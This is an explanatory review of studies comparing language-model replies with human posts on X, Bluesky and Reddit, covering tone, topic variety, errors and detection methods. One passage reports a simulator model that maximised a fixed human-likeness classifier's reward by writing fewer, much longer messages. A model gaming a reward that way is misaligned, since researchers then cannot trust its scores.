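# How language models idealise human communication: positive tone, topical variety and missing errors

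## How model text is produced and compared with human text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write much of what people used to write themselves, including emails, product reviews and social media replies. Social scientists also use them as cheap stand-ins for human participants. Both uses raise the question of how closely model text resembles what a person would have written. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) compared model replies with real ones on X, formerly Twitter. They reported that the model's replies expressed more positive emotion and covered more topics. They also suggested, without measuring it, that model text may lack the errors and inconsistent style of real posts, and they described an overall tendency towards "ideal" rather than authentic communication. Idealised communication, in this sense,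 is text that is more positive, orderly and correct than what people write in the same situation.

In an invented example, a city council posts on X about a new parking charge. A resident might reply, "oh brilliant, ANOTHER charge. you lot definately never park here do you". A chatbot told to reply as an ordinary user might write, "I understand the need to fund local services, but this will be hard on families and small businesses. Hopefully the council can find a fairer solution!" The resident is angry and sarcastic, sticks to one grievance and misspells a word. The chatbot mentions council funding, families and small businesses, ends hopefully and makes no mistakes.

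### From predicting text to imitating people

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, a word or part of a word, given everything that comes before it. After "This new charge is a", a model might give "disgrace" a probability of 0.2, "joke" 0.15 and "step" 0.05, and spread the rest over thousands of other continuations. The program draws one of them at random according to those probabilities (adjustable sampling settings make the likeliest words more or less dominant), adds it to the text and repeats the process. If c is the text the model starts from, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the single steps:

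P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A base model is trained on a very large body of web pages, books and other writing, and can only continue text. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023) used six base models in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*. Because an instruction to write a news item would have been of little use, they gave each model the headline of a real New York Times article and the first three words of its opening paragraph, and the model continued from there.

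Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on requests paired with good answers, a step known as instruction tuning. They then train it on people's judgements of which answers are better, often using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The resulting instruction-tuned model follows requests and has also acquired a manner of answering. Some studies compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, which is one of the few ways to separate the effects of post-training from those of the original training text.

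Researchers have several ways to make an assistant sound like an irritated resident, which it does not do by default. The simplest is a persona prompt, an instruction to write as a described person. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had another model write these descriptions from each user's past replies, covering interests, style and usual topics. They also tried adding ten of the user's real replies to the prompt as examples of style. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas prompts and examples change only the text it continues. Training resumes on material from the relevant setting, such as real replies on X, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until similar replies become more probable. Münker and colleagues gave their model three of a user's earlier exchanges and a new post, then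 trained it to produce the reply the user had written.

### Why the human text has to match

A count of cheerful words in model text means little by itself, because human language leans positive too. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, including books, news, song lyrics, film subtitles and Twitter. They paid native speakers to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (most negative) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most positive), and gathered about five million ratings. In all 24 collections the median word scored above 5. They warn that this finding about vocabulary does not mean every text is positive.

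Model text shows a positivity skew only when it has a higher share of positive emotion or sentiment than human text written in the same setting, such as replies to the same post or answers to the same question. Comparing model replies about politics with human restaurant reviews would mostly measure the difference in topic.

The first comparisons of this kind tested models that have long been replaced. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, January 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers to the same questions. ChatGPT's answers were more formal and more neutral, clearly less negative, and slightly less positive. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found more joy and less fear and disgust in the news their base models generated than in the newspaper's own paragraphs.

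The difference between the two results matters for later measurements. A model's text can seem more pleasant than people's because it adds cheer or because it leaves out anger. Only added cheer is a positivity skew in the strict sense, and ChatGPT in early 2023 mostly left out anger.

Human and model texts are also seldom perfectly matched. In the news comparison, the journalists had the whole article to draw on when they wrote their opening paragraphs, whereas the models had a headline and three words. Many of the human answers that Guo and colleagues collected came from experts or had received high votes from web users, so they were probably tidier than the average reply on the same sites.

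### Measuring tone

Most studies measure tone with a sentiment or emotion classifier, a model trained on texts that people have given labels such as positive, negative or neutral. Münker and colleagues used separate classifiers for sentiment, emotion and topic, all trained on tweets. Classifiers are fast and can handle wording that a word list would miss, but they respond to surface cues. Guo and colleagues caution that "but" or "sorry" can easily tip a classifier towards a negative label. Irony can cause the opposite error, and a classifier may well label "oh brilliant, ANOTHER charge" as positive. Münker and colleagues list irony among the things their analysis does not capture.

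These errors affect the two kinds of text differently. The volunteers who read Guo and colleagues' collection noted that people are fond of irony and that ChatGPT did not use it, while "I'm sorry to hear that" was one of ChatGPT's stock phrases. Missing irony makes human text seem more positive than it is, and misreading "sorry" makes model text seem more negative. Both errors would lead the classifier to understate any positivity skew in the model text.

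Word-list tools are older and easier to inspect. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) looks up each word of a text in its dictionaries and reports what percentage falls into each of about 80 categories, such as positive emotion or anger. Human judges decided which words belong in each category. LIWC's own makers, Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), write in *The Psychological Meaning of Words* that such programs ignore context, irony, sarcasm and idioms, so "I'm mad about him" counts as anger. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant checked some of its categories by hand in online posts by eight users. In the worst cases, only 49.6% of the words LIWC assigned to a category belonged there, and it found only 41.7% of the words it should have. Eight users is a small sample, but the errors are large enough to make small differences between human and model text hard to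 trust.

VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, built for social media, gives each entry a strength between −4 and +4, averaged over ten raters. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5, and the list of about 7,500 entries includes slang and emoticons. Five rules then adjust the scores:

- exclamation marks strengthen them;
- so do capitals on an emotional word;
- words such as "extremely" or "marginally" raise or lower them;
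- negation reverses them;
- "but" halves the weight of what precedes it and raises the weight of what follows by half.

In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", the word scores alone add up to +0.6. The rule for "but" changes the total to 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2, which is closer to how a reader would take the sentence. On a set of tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of 20 human raters, about as well as a single rater's did. VADER has no rule for sarcasm, and it ignores misspelled emotional words that are not on its list. Correctly spelled model text loses nothing this way, while human text may lose both insults and praise, so the direction of the resulting error is hard to predict.

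Empath is broader, with about 200 categories that cover topics as well as emotions. Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016) started each category with a few seed words, used a program to find words that occur in similar contexts, and had crowd workers remove unsuitable ones. Empath's counts correlate with LIWC's at 0.906. The program learned word associations from 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction, which the researchers chose because such stories describe feelings explicitly. Fiction is a reasonable source for emotion words but may be less suitable for analysing political arguments on Reddit.

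### Measuring likeness

Other measures ask how close two texts are overall. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two vectors u and v:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pagan and colleagues computed it between each model reply and the human reply to the same post. A low score is hard to interpret without a baseline, since two people answering the same post would also write different things.

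Münker and colleagues applied the same formula to whole collections. They averaged each feature, such as the score for joy, over all human replies and over all model replies, then compared the two lists of averages. These similarity scores can be high even when the tone differs plainly. For topics, emotions and sentiment together, human and unadapted model replies scored about 0.97 in both German and English, although the model's replies were markedly more positive. For example, if 60% of human replies are angry, 20% joyful, 10% optimistic and 10% sad, and the model's figures are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, joyful replies are half again as common in the model's set, but the cosine similarity is still 0.98. Averages also hide spread, so a set of replies that are all alike can match a very mixed set.

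Detectability is how accurately a classifier can separate model text from human text. Pagan and colleagues trained a classifier based on the language model BERT on equal numbers of human and model replies, then tested it on replies not used in training. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and means that the classifier found no usable difference. A higher accuracy shows that the texts differ, but not how. Low accuracy does not guarantee that the tone is similar. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the harder models to detect, but they were also among those that differed from people on the most Empath categories.

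Detection scores also depend heavily on the test. A detector that Guo and colleagues trained on full answers scored 99.8 out of 100 on other full answers and 81.9 on single sentences. In their review of earlier work in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) note that detectors also get much worse on paraphrased text and on material unlike their training data. Detectability is best used to rank models within one study, because an accuracy of 80% on short posts is not comparable to 80% on long essays.

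### Variety within a text and across texts

In the claim about topics, "diverse" can refer to the range of subjects within one reply or across many replies. If ten people answered a post about a cancelled train, one might swear at the operator, another ask about refunds, a third blame the government and a fourth joke about walking to work. Each reply would stick to one subject, but the ten would have little in common. Ten model replies to the same post might each mention the inconvenience, the refund, the staff shortage and the hope of better service, so each would cover four subjects, but all ten would cover the same four.

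Variety within a text is the number of topics that one post or answer touches on. Variety across texts is how much posts or answers differ from one another. In the train example, the model's replies have more variety within each text but less across texts, so whether a report that models are "more diverse" is correct depends on which kind of variety it means.

The two call for different measurements. A topic classifier or Empath, run on each text separately, gives an idea of variety within it. For variety across texts, researchers look at how similar the embeddings in a set are to one another, or at vocabulary. Guo and colleagues divided the number of different words in all answers, V, by the total number of words, which is the average length L times the number of answers N, and multiplied by 100:

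D = 100 × V / (L × N)

People scored 2.33 in English and ChatGPT 1.41. Longer texts score lower because words start to repeat, and ChatGPT's answers averaged 198 words against 143 for people. But ChatGPT also used fewer different words in total, about 66,600 against 79,200 over the same number of answers, so length cannot explain the gap. Later studies reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues also report a narrower vocabulary in model text, as well as greater similarity between authors who write with a model's help.

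Guo and colleagues' volunteers thought that ChatGPT kept strictly to the question while people wandered off it. This early evidence on variety within a text conflicts with the finding from X. Length also complicates this comparison, because a longer answer has room for more subjects, so topic counts are only fair between texts of similar length.

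## Replies on X: the study that named the three differences

Münker and colleagues searched X for keywords from American and German politics and collected about 7.8 million English and 3.4 million German posts and replies from the first half of 2023. They kept only direct replies to a post and grouped them by user. They dropped exchanges with links, images or GIFs, because the model could not open them. They also removed the users who replied most often, so no remaining user contributed more than 24 exchanges. They assigned each remaining user to either the training set or the test set, so that a fine-tuned model could learn how people on X tend to write without memorising the people it would later imitate.

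### Three old replies and a new post

Each test item contains three posts, one user's replies to them, and a fourth post. The researchers held back the user's real reply to the fourth post and asked the model to write one. They presented the three earlier replies as if the model had written them, and instructed it to act as a social media user and stay consistent with its earlier style and opinions. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026) had introduced this kind of task with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B.

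The new study used two versions of Qwen3 8B, a small open model from 2025. The first was the instruction-tuned model as its developers released it, working from the prompt alone. The published data label its output "base model reply", but it was not a base model in the usual sense because it had been through post-training. For the second version, the researchers fine-tuned the model separately for each language on 5,000 examples. They went through the examples once and corrected the model only for errors in the final reply, which took about 100 minutes on a single graphics card.

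Each version generated one reply to each of 1,000 test items per language, and the team kept every output, however long or incoherent. The sampling settings favoured likely words, which may have made unusual spellings rarer.

The comparison is well matched by the standards of this field. Every test item has one human reply and two model replies to the same post, with the same history behind them, so a difference in topic cannot come from people and models answering different posts.

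### Similarity between whole sets of replies

The team measured four kinds of features. NeLa, a toolkit designed for news articles, measured complexity, style, bias, emotion and moral language. The program spaCy counted parts of speech, names and grammatical relations. Three classifiers scored topic, emotion and sentiment. The team also used an embedding model and a clustering method to group similar replies, then compared how each set of replies was distributed across the groups.

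For a set of replies C and a feature i, the researchers averaged the feature's score over every reply d in the set:

f̄ᵢ(C) = (1 / |C|) × Σ Fᵢ(d)

For each set C, the averages of all features in a group form a vector, v(C) = [f̄₁(C), f̄₂(C), …]. The similarity of two sets is the cosine similarity of their vectors.

| Features | Language | Human and prompted | Human and fine-tuned | Prompted and fine-tuned |
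|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and complexity (NeLa) | German | 0.791 | 0.805 | 0.700 |
| | English | 0.841 | 0.896 | 0.841 |
| Grammar (spaCy) | German | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.944 |
| | English | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.936 |
| Topic, emotion, sentiment | German | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| | English | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.979 |
| Clusters of similar texts | German | 0.802 | 0.971 | 0.744 |
| | English | 0.898 | 0.962 | 0.832 |

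Fine-tuning brought the model closer to people in every row, but by very different amounts. The German cluster score rose from 0.80 to 0.97, while the German score for style and complexity hardly changed. Results from other comparisons conflict on how much fine-tuning helps.

Münker and colleagues describe one consistent ranking, in which human and fine-tuned replies are most alike, human and prompted replies come next, and the two model versions are least alike. The rows for topic, emotion and sentiment do not follow it. In both languages, the prompted replies resemble the fine-tuned ones more than they resemble the human ones. (The English row for style and complexity also breaks the ranking, but only by 0.0002 before rounding.)

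The exception matters because these rows concern tone and topic. If the cosines are converted to angles, the prompted model's profile of topics, emotions and sentiment in English was about 13 degrees from the human one. Fine-tuning moved that profile by about 12 degrees but left it 11 degrees from the human one, only 2 degrees closer. In German the gap shrank from 14 degrees to 9. Fine-tuning clearly changed the topics or tone of the English replies, but much of that change did not make them more like real users' replies.

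Cosine scores can stay high even when tone clearly differs, so these figures do not contradict the differences in tone and topic that the researchers report from their plots.

Averages also cannot show how closely each generated reply matches the real one. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger measured this in their earlier experiments. For English replies from the prompted Llama model, the correlation between generated and real replies was only 0.34 for both topics and emotions. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.54 for topics and 0.48 for emotions. In German, all four correlations were between 0.04 and 0.13, with a wide margin of error. That study used a different model and only the most active users, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they do show that a model can predict individual replies poorly.

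Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, found something similar with Qwen3 8B itself. After fine-tuning, its German replies were close to the right length and shared more phrases with the real ones, but their distance in meaning from the real replies stayed at about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 2. The prompts in that study contained a short biography and up to 29 earlier exchanges, which gave the model much more information than three old replies.

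### Sorting human, prompted and fine-tuned replies

As a second test, Münker and colleagues trained a classifier to sort replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. They report F1 scores, which combine two rates. For the prompted class, these are the share of replies labelled prompted that really are prompted, and the share of all prompted replies that the classifier finds. The macro F1 is the plain average over the three classes, and guessing would give about 0.33.

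The best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English. It combined word counts, word vectors and the features described above. Prompted replies were the easiest to recognise, with F1 scores of 0.83 in German and 0.80 in English. The F1 scores for human and fine-tuned replies were between 0.64 and 0.69.

A much simpler classifier did almost as well on the prompted replies, scoring 0.83 in German and 0.78 in English. It used only tf-idf, which counts words and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts, so the prompted model's word choice is enough to identify it. On English human and fine-tuned replies, however, the same classifier scored 0.52 and 0.50. A classifier that recognised every prompted reply and guessed at random on the rest would score about 0.5 on both, so word counts alone barely separated the fine-tuned model from real users.

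These results support the general claim that an assistant given three examples of a user's style still does not write like that user. Like any detection score, though, they don't show whether tone contributes to the difference.

### Positive emotion

The claim about tone is based on plots of classifier scores for the English replies. Münker and colleagues write that the prompted model's replies had "significantly higher proportions" of positive emotion than human ones, but they give neither the size of the difference nor a statistical test. They don't plot scores for the German replies. They take the agreement between the languages as a sign that their findings generalise, but warn that the English and German collections differ too much to compare directly.

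What the plots can show depends on the emotion classifier, which labels each tweet with the best fitting of four emotions (anger, joy, sadness and optimism) and has no option for a neutral tweet. The classifier comes from the toolkit that *TweetNLP* (2022) describes. Its training data originally had 11 emotions, and a tweet could have several. *TweetEval* (2020), the benchmark that supplied the data, kept only the tweets with a single emotion and, because few were left, only the four most common emotions.

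The classifier must therefore label a reply such as "The vote is on Tuesday" as angry, joyful, sad or optimistic. The four scores add up to 1, so when the anger score falls, at least one other score must rise. Suppose a user's furious reply scores 0.7 for anger and 0.1 for each of the other three emotions. The model answers the same post with a flat factual remark, and because the remark contains no emotional cues, the classifier gives each emotion 0.25. The combined score for joy and optimism is then 0.2 for the user's reply and 0.5 for the model's, although the model expressed neither emotion.

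Readers therefore can't distinguish added cheer from missing anger in the plots. A sentiment classifier could help, because it has a neutral label. The researchers ran one, but they used its scores in the combined similarity figures and not in the plots.

Model replies have a higher share of positive emotion, but some are still hostile. In one example from Schwager and colleagues, a post complained that the sweet brand Skittles had gone "woke". The real user replied that they had never liked Skittles anyway. An unadapted Llama 3.1 8B, given the user's biography and past replies, swore and called the poster a total loser. When another post grumbled about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user sympathised, while the fine-tuned Llama told the poster to be grateful for having a job. These selected examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that an instruction-tuned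 model can be ruder than the person it imitates.

The study on X is reasonable evidence that Qwen3 8B's English replies received more positive labels than human replies. It does not show how large the difference was, or whether it came from warmth or restraint.

### More topics, or more topics per reply

The second claim is that the prompted model's replies were more "topically diverse". The evidence is again the English plots, and how to read them depends on whether the topic classifier can assign more than one topic to a reply.

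A tweet can have more than one topic. The researchers used Cardiff NLP's *tweet-topic-21-multi*, a classifier that scores each of 19 topics separately and assigns every topic that scores at least 0.5. Its documentation gives the example "It is great to see athletes promoting awareness for climate change", which receives both "news & social concern" and "sports". For the training data, Antypas, Ushio and colleagues (2022), in *Twitter Topic Classification*, had five people label each of about 11,000 tweets and kept every topic that at least two of them chose. Half of the tweets had one topic, 35% had two, 12% had three, and a few had more, up to six.

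A reply that touches on several subjects therefore raises several topic averages at once. If a topic counts as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, the averages for all topics add up to the mean number of topics per reply:

Σᵢ f̄ᵢ(C) = (1 / |C|) × Σ (number of topics in d)

This sum measures variety within a text. It contains no information about variety across texts.

If four people answer a post about school closures, and one writes about politics, another about family life, another about business and another about health, each topic averages 0.25. If a model then writes four replies that each mention all four subjects, every average is 1. In a plot of topic scores, the model's set would look richer on every topic, even though its replies all cover the same subjects and the human replies share none. The cosine similarity between the two sets of averages would be exactly 1, because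 it compares only the proportions between topics.

The reported spread is therefore at least as likely to mean that each reply covered more topics as that the replies varied more from one another. Comparisons of survey answers and YouTube comments separate these two possibilities more clearly. The cluster scores come closer to measuring variety across texts, since they depend on how replies are distributed over groups of similar texts. But they only show that the prompted model's distribution differed from the human one. The score would be low whether the model's replies crowded into a few groups or scattered over more groups than people's did.

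Length may account for some of the extra topics, since Münker and colleagues did not correct for it in their topic comparison. When Schwager and colleagues prompted Qwen3 8B on similar material from X, its replies were about 1.6 times as long as the real ones in both languages. After fine-tuning, they were slightly shorter than the real ones. In the same English test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote only 1.1 times as much as people, so wordiness depends partly on the model. Llama also needed about five earlier exchanges as examples before the length of its replies settled down, and Münker and colleagues supplied three.

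The classifier may also be less suited to the human replies than to the model's. Antypas and colleagues excluded replies when they collected the tweets it was trained on, and they filtered out abusive words and incomplete sentences. Political replies on X are often abusive or incomplete. In one example from Schwager and colleagues, a user answered a post about the hottest month on record with only "LOL". The classifier is unlikely to assign a topic to such a reply, whereas a model's full, polite sentence is much more like the tweets in its training data. If the classifier misses topics more often in human replies, the model's replies will seem more varied, compared with the human ones, than they are.

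Accuracy also varies widely by topic. The best model that Antypas and colleagues tested, which is of the same type as the published classifier, had F1 scores out of 100 of 95 for sports and 85 for news and social concern, but only 45 for daily life, 35 for arts and culture and 31 for other hobbies. In replies to political posts, extra variety in topics would have to come largely from subjects other than news, several of which the classifier recognises poorly. The problem is probably greater for German, because the training tweets were all in English and the documentation recommends the classifier only for English.

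It is also unclear how political the English material was. Münker and colleagues say they collected it with political keywords. Schwager and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with theirs, describe an English collection of the same size but a different method. They took 100 politically active accounts, added everyone those accounts followed, and gathered up to 3,200 tweets and replies from each. Their printed examples include a death in the family and the pointless meeting as well as politics. If the two collections are the same, the English replies could cover many more subjects than the description "political discourse" suggests, and the plots may look different for purely political replies.

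### Missing errors

Münker and colleagues support the claim about errors differently from the other two. In their discussion, they suggest that language models may lean towards "ideal" communication, "potentially missing the natural variation, errors, and stylistic inconsistencies" of real posts, and they cite a review article in support. None of the features they describe counts misspellings, slang or typing slips.

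They draw the suggestion from the cluster scores, where prompted replies were furthest from human ones relative to fine-tuned replies. Those scores are weak evidence for it because they show only that the prompted model's replies fell into different groups from people's. That could happen if the replies were too tidy, too long, too repetitive or about other things. The scores don't measure whether the replies were closer to an ideal.

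The grammatical features are slightly better evidence that model text is more orderly. The prompted model used conjunctions such as "and" and "because" in a distinctive way, which the researchers interpret as a sign that its sentences are more complex than those people write on X. But complex sentences can still contain errors, and an angry user can easily write a long, badly punctuated one full of conjunctions.

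Errors may have helped the word-count classifier. It counts a misspelling such as "definately" as a separate word, which would be good evidence of a human writer if the model never produced it. But the classifier converted all text to lower case, so it could not have used irregular capitals. The published results do not show which words it relied on.

*When Detection Fails* (2025) includes a misspelling measure that averaged 0.017 for human posts, 0.006 for an unadapted GPT-4o-mini and 0.016 for the same model after fine-tuning. Researchers could make the same count in the dataset from X without generating new text, because it contains each human reply alongside the prompted and fine-tuned replies to the same post.

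## Nine models on X, Bluesky and Reddit: which differences remain after adjustment

Münker and colleagues tested one small model with one prompt and one round of fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues had already published a broader comparison in November 2025, with nine models, three platforms and five ways of setting up the models. They wanted to know how far improved prompts and extra training can close the gap between model and human replies. They call their measures a "computational Turing test". Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's, and Pagan and colleagues use software as the judge instead of people.

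### Data and measures

The human text came from 250 users of X, 492 users of r/politics (a Reddit forum about American politics) and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X. Each cluster counts as one user. With 20 replies per user, the collections contain about 5,000, 9,800 and 1,200 replies respectively.

All nine models are free to download. Eight have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion. Four are base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B. The other five were post-trained: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Llama model that the company DeepSeek trained to reason step by step.

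Each model had to answer a post as the user would, but in one sentence. Real users had no such limit, so some of the differences in length may come from the instruction.

The BERT detector's human examples were a random sample from other conversations, so this part of the test is less closely matched than the similarity scores or the comparison by Münker and colleagues.

Pagan and colleagues trained a Random Forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to find out which features distinguished the models' replies from human ones. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether a reply contains a hashtag or has unusually long words. The method then ranks the features by how much they contributed to the classification. The features included punctuation, emojis, VADER's sentiment scores and a toxicity score from a model that detects insults and abuse.

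Finally, they compared human and model replies on Empath's 194 categories. About ten of these comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they applied a correction that limits the share of false positives.

### Differences under a persona prompt

When the models had only a persona description, the detector was at least 85% accurate for every model on every platform. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all models. Hashtags and emojis also helped on X, and word count and average word length helped on Bluesky and Reddit.

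In the Empath comparison, positive emotion, affection and optimism were among the categories that most often differed between model and human texts. The gaps were widest on Reddit, where all nine models differed from people on at least 12 of the 20 most frequently affected categories.

Reddit had differences in the most categories, followed by X and then Bluesky. The collections rank in the same order by size. A larger sample makes small differences statistically significant, so this ranking may be a poor guide to which platform is hardest to imitate.

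These results show that emotional language helps distinguish model text from users' text, but they are weaker evidence of a positivity skew than they may seem. The Random Forest shows that toxicity is useful for telling the texts apart, but not which texts are more toxic, and a count of significant Empath categories has the same limitation. The models may well have been milder and more cheerful than the users, but these rankings would look the same if they had been harsher.

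Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, imitate users of the forum r/science. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, they report that the model's comments contained less joy and more anger than the real ones.

Their own statistics suggest the opposite, that the generated comments had more joy and less anger than the real ones. They subtracted the generated score from the real one and tested whether the average difference was zero. The difference was negative for joy (t = −29.79) and positive for anger (t = 42.96). For formality, they interpret the signs in the opposite way from joy and anger, and conclude that Gemini was more formal than the users. The paper is therefore not a reliable counterexample to the positivity skew, and may be another instance of it.

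### The five set-ups

Pagan and colleagues started with a bare request to reply to the post and added one element at a time.

The first addition, the persona description, made almost no difference to the detector's accuracy, and some models' replies became slightly easier to detect. A result from Schwager and colleagues suggests that this is because a biography can describe someone as a sarcastic conservative without showing how short their replies are. With no information about the user, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote English replies 4.4 times as long as the real ones. The ratio rose to 4.9 with a written biography and fell to 1.1 with the user's past replies.

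Persona prompts can, however, make a model more convincing to human judges. In the live-chat experiment in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt, and far less often without one. Pagan and colleagues argue that people notice whether a text is plausible but miss finer patterns in its wording. That would also explain why models can pass tests with human readers, such as those in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), and still be detected by a classifier.

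The next set-up added ten of the user's real replies, which cut the detector's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The fourth added context retrieval, in which a program searches the user's earlier posts for material related to the new post and puts it in the prompt. This cut accuracy by a further 2 to 10 points. Both additions made almost every model's text harder to detect.

The last step was fine-tuning with a method that trains a small set of parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This made several instruction-tuned models harder to detect and some base models much easier to detect.

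With the best set-up for each model, the detector's accuracy was typically about 10 points lower than with the persona prompt alone, and in a few cases 15 to 20 points lower. The models also became more alike. The detector was still right about 75 to 85% of the time on the base models, which were the hardest to detect.

### Sounding human and saying what the person said

As the replies became harder to detect, they also became less similar to the users' real replies. Median similarity fell from 0.18 with the persona prompt to 0.16 with the best set-up on X, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, and from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky. This is surprising, because retrieval gave the models the user's own posts on related subjects.

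One possible reason is that assistants tend to echo the post they answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), replies from all sixteen models, base and instruction-tuned, shared more vocabulary with the message they answered than the human reply did. A reply that repeats the post's subject will usually overlap with what the user wrote about it, while a looser reply may sound more human but miss the user's point.

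Pagan and colleagues examined the tension more directly. They had each model write 20 replies to every post, then used two methods to choose one. The first picked the reply closest in meaning to the user's real reply, and the second used a Random Forest to pick the reply most likely to pass as human.

In the parking example, the resident complained that councillors never park in the area. The first method might select "Another charge from people who never have to park here." The second might select "lol ok who voted for this", which sounds human but makes a different point.

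| Median similarity to the real reply | X | Reddit | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, one reply | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Best set-up, closest in meaning of 20 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Best set-up, most human-looking of 20 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

(The persona medians for X and Bluesky differ slightly from those above because Pagan and colleagues give different values in the two comparisons.)

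Choosing the most human-looking reply lowered the detector's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points for most models. The gains in similarity are partly automatic, since the highest of 20 scores cannot be below their average. Choosing replies by similarity also requires the real reply, which a researcher simulating a new conversation would not have.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that style and meaning are competing goals. Their selection results fit a weaker conclusion, that the two are largely unrelated. If the goals competed strongly, choosing for style and choosing for meaning would pick the same reply less often than the 5% expected by chance, but they did so in about 5 to 10% of cases. Choosing for meaning left the replies about as detectable as before, or slightly less so, and choosing for style kept similarity close to the level of the best set-up. Similarity did fall between the persona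 prompt and the best set-up, but this may be due to those particular prompts.

Later work suggests that a model can improve on both content and naturalness at once. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play people using a chatbot. They rewarded it for conveying everything the user wanted and for writing messages that a classifier labelled as human. It conveyed 88% of the required points and passed their naturalness check in 71.8% of conversations, the best result on both measures among the simulators they tested. This may not hold for social media, because conveying a given task is easier to define than guessing what a stranger would say on X.

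The same experiment shows that a model can become harder for a classifier to detect without becoming more like real users. When Gul and colleagues kept the classifier fixed, the model reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. They therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps. A low detection score is more convincing when the detector has been trained on the model's latest output, as it had in the comparison by Pagan and colleagues.

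### What remained after adjustment

Differences in formatting shrank most. On X, hashtags and emojis were among the best clues under the persona prompt, but in the best set-ups average word length, toxicity and the share of capital letters replaced them. Average word length became the strongest clue on all three platforms, and toxicity rose to the top three on X and Reddit.

That rise could occur even if human and model replies had become more alike in toxicity. Importance in a Random Forest is relative, so toxicity can move up the ranking when hashtags stop helping to distinguish the replies.

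After adjustment, only seven Empath categories still differed between human and model texts on X, and only for three of the nine models. On Bluesky, about 15 categories still differed, for five models, and on Reddit more categories did. Affection and optimism no longer differed for most models. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion on Reddit.

Pagan and colleagues describe emotion as the aspect of human writing that is hardest for models to imitate. That holds for the study as a whole, but on X, once the models were given examples and context, most no longer differed measurably from real users in their emotional vocabulary. The toxicity score, which does not rely on a word list, still helped to distinguish model texts from human ones on X.

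### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Text from the base models was the hardest to detect, both with the persona prompt and in almost all of the best set-ups. Pagan and colleagues suggest that post-training gives text regular stylistic patterns that make it easier to recognise.

Only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B appear in both base and instruction-tuned form, and the two Mistral models have different version numbers. Gemma, Qwen and the DeepSeek model have no base counterpart in the study, so their higher detection rates could come from differences in size or training data rather than instruction tuning.

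Several other studies support the general finding, with some complications. In all eight matched pairs in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, the instruction-tuned model stayed closer in meaning to the message it was answering. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, matched human style well on a dimension where most other models failed. But davinci-002 was also the last model in that comparison trained without text written by earlier language models, so its lack of post-training may not fully explain the match.

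The choice of model pair matters too. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how predictable a model finds human stories compared with its own. Instruction tuning widened this gap in predictability in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, the best-matched pair that Pagan and colleagues have, was one of the two exceptions.

The base models were harder to detect, but their tone was not clearly closer to that of users. Two of the three models whose Empath categories still differed on X were base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus. The instruction-tuned Llama was easier to detect but no longer differed from users on any category. The study provides reasonable evidence that post-training makes text more recognisable, but little evidence that it causes the positivity skew. It can't separate the effects of different stages of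 post-training because it compares only finished models.

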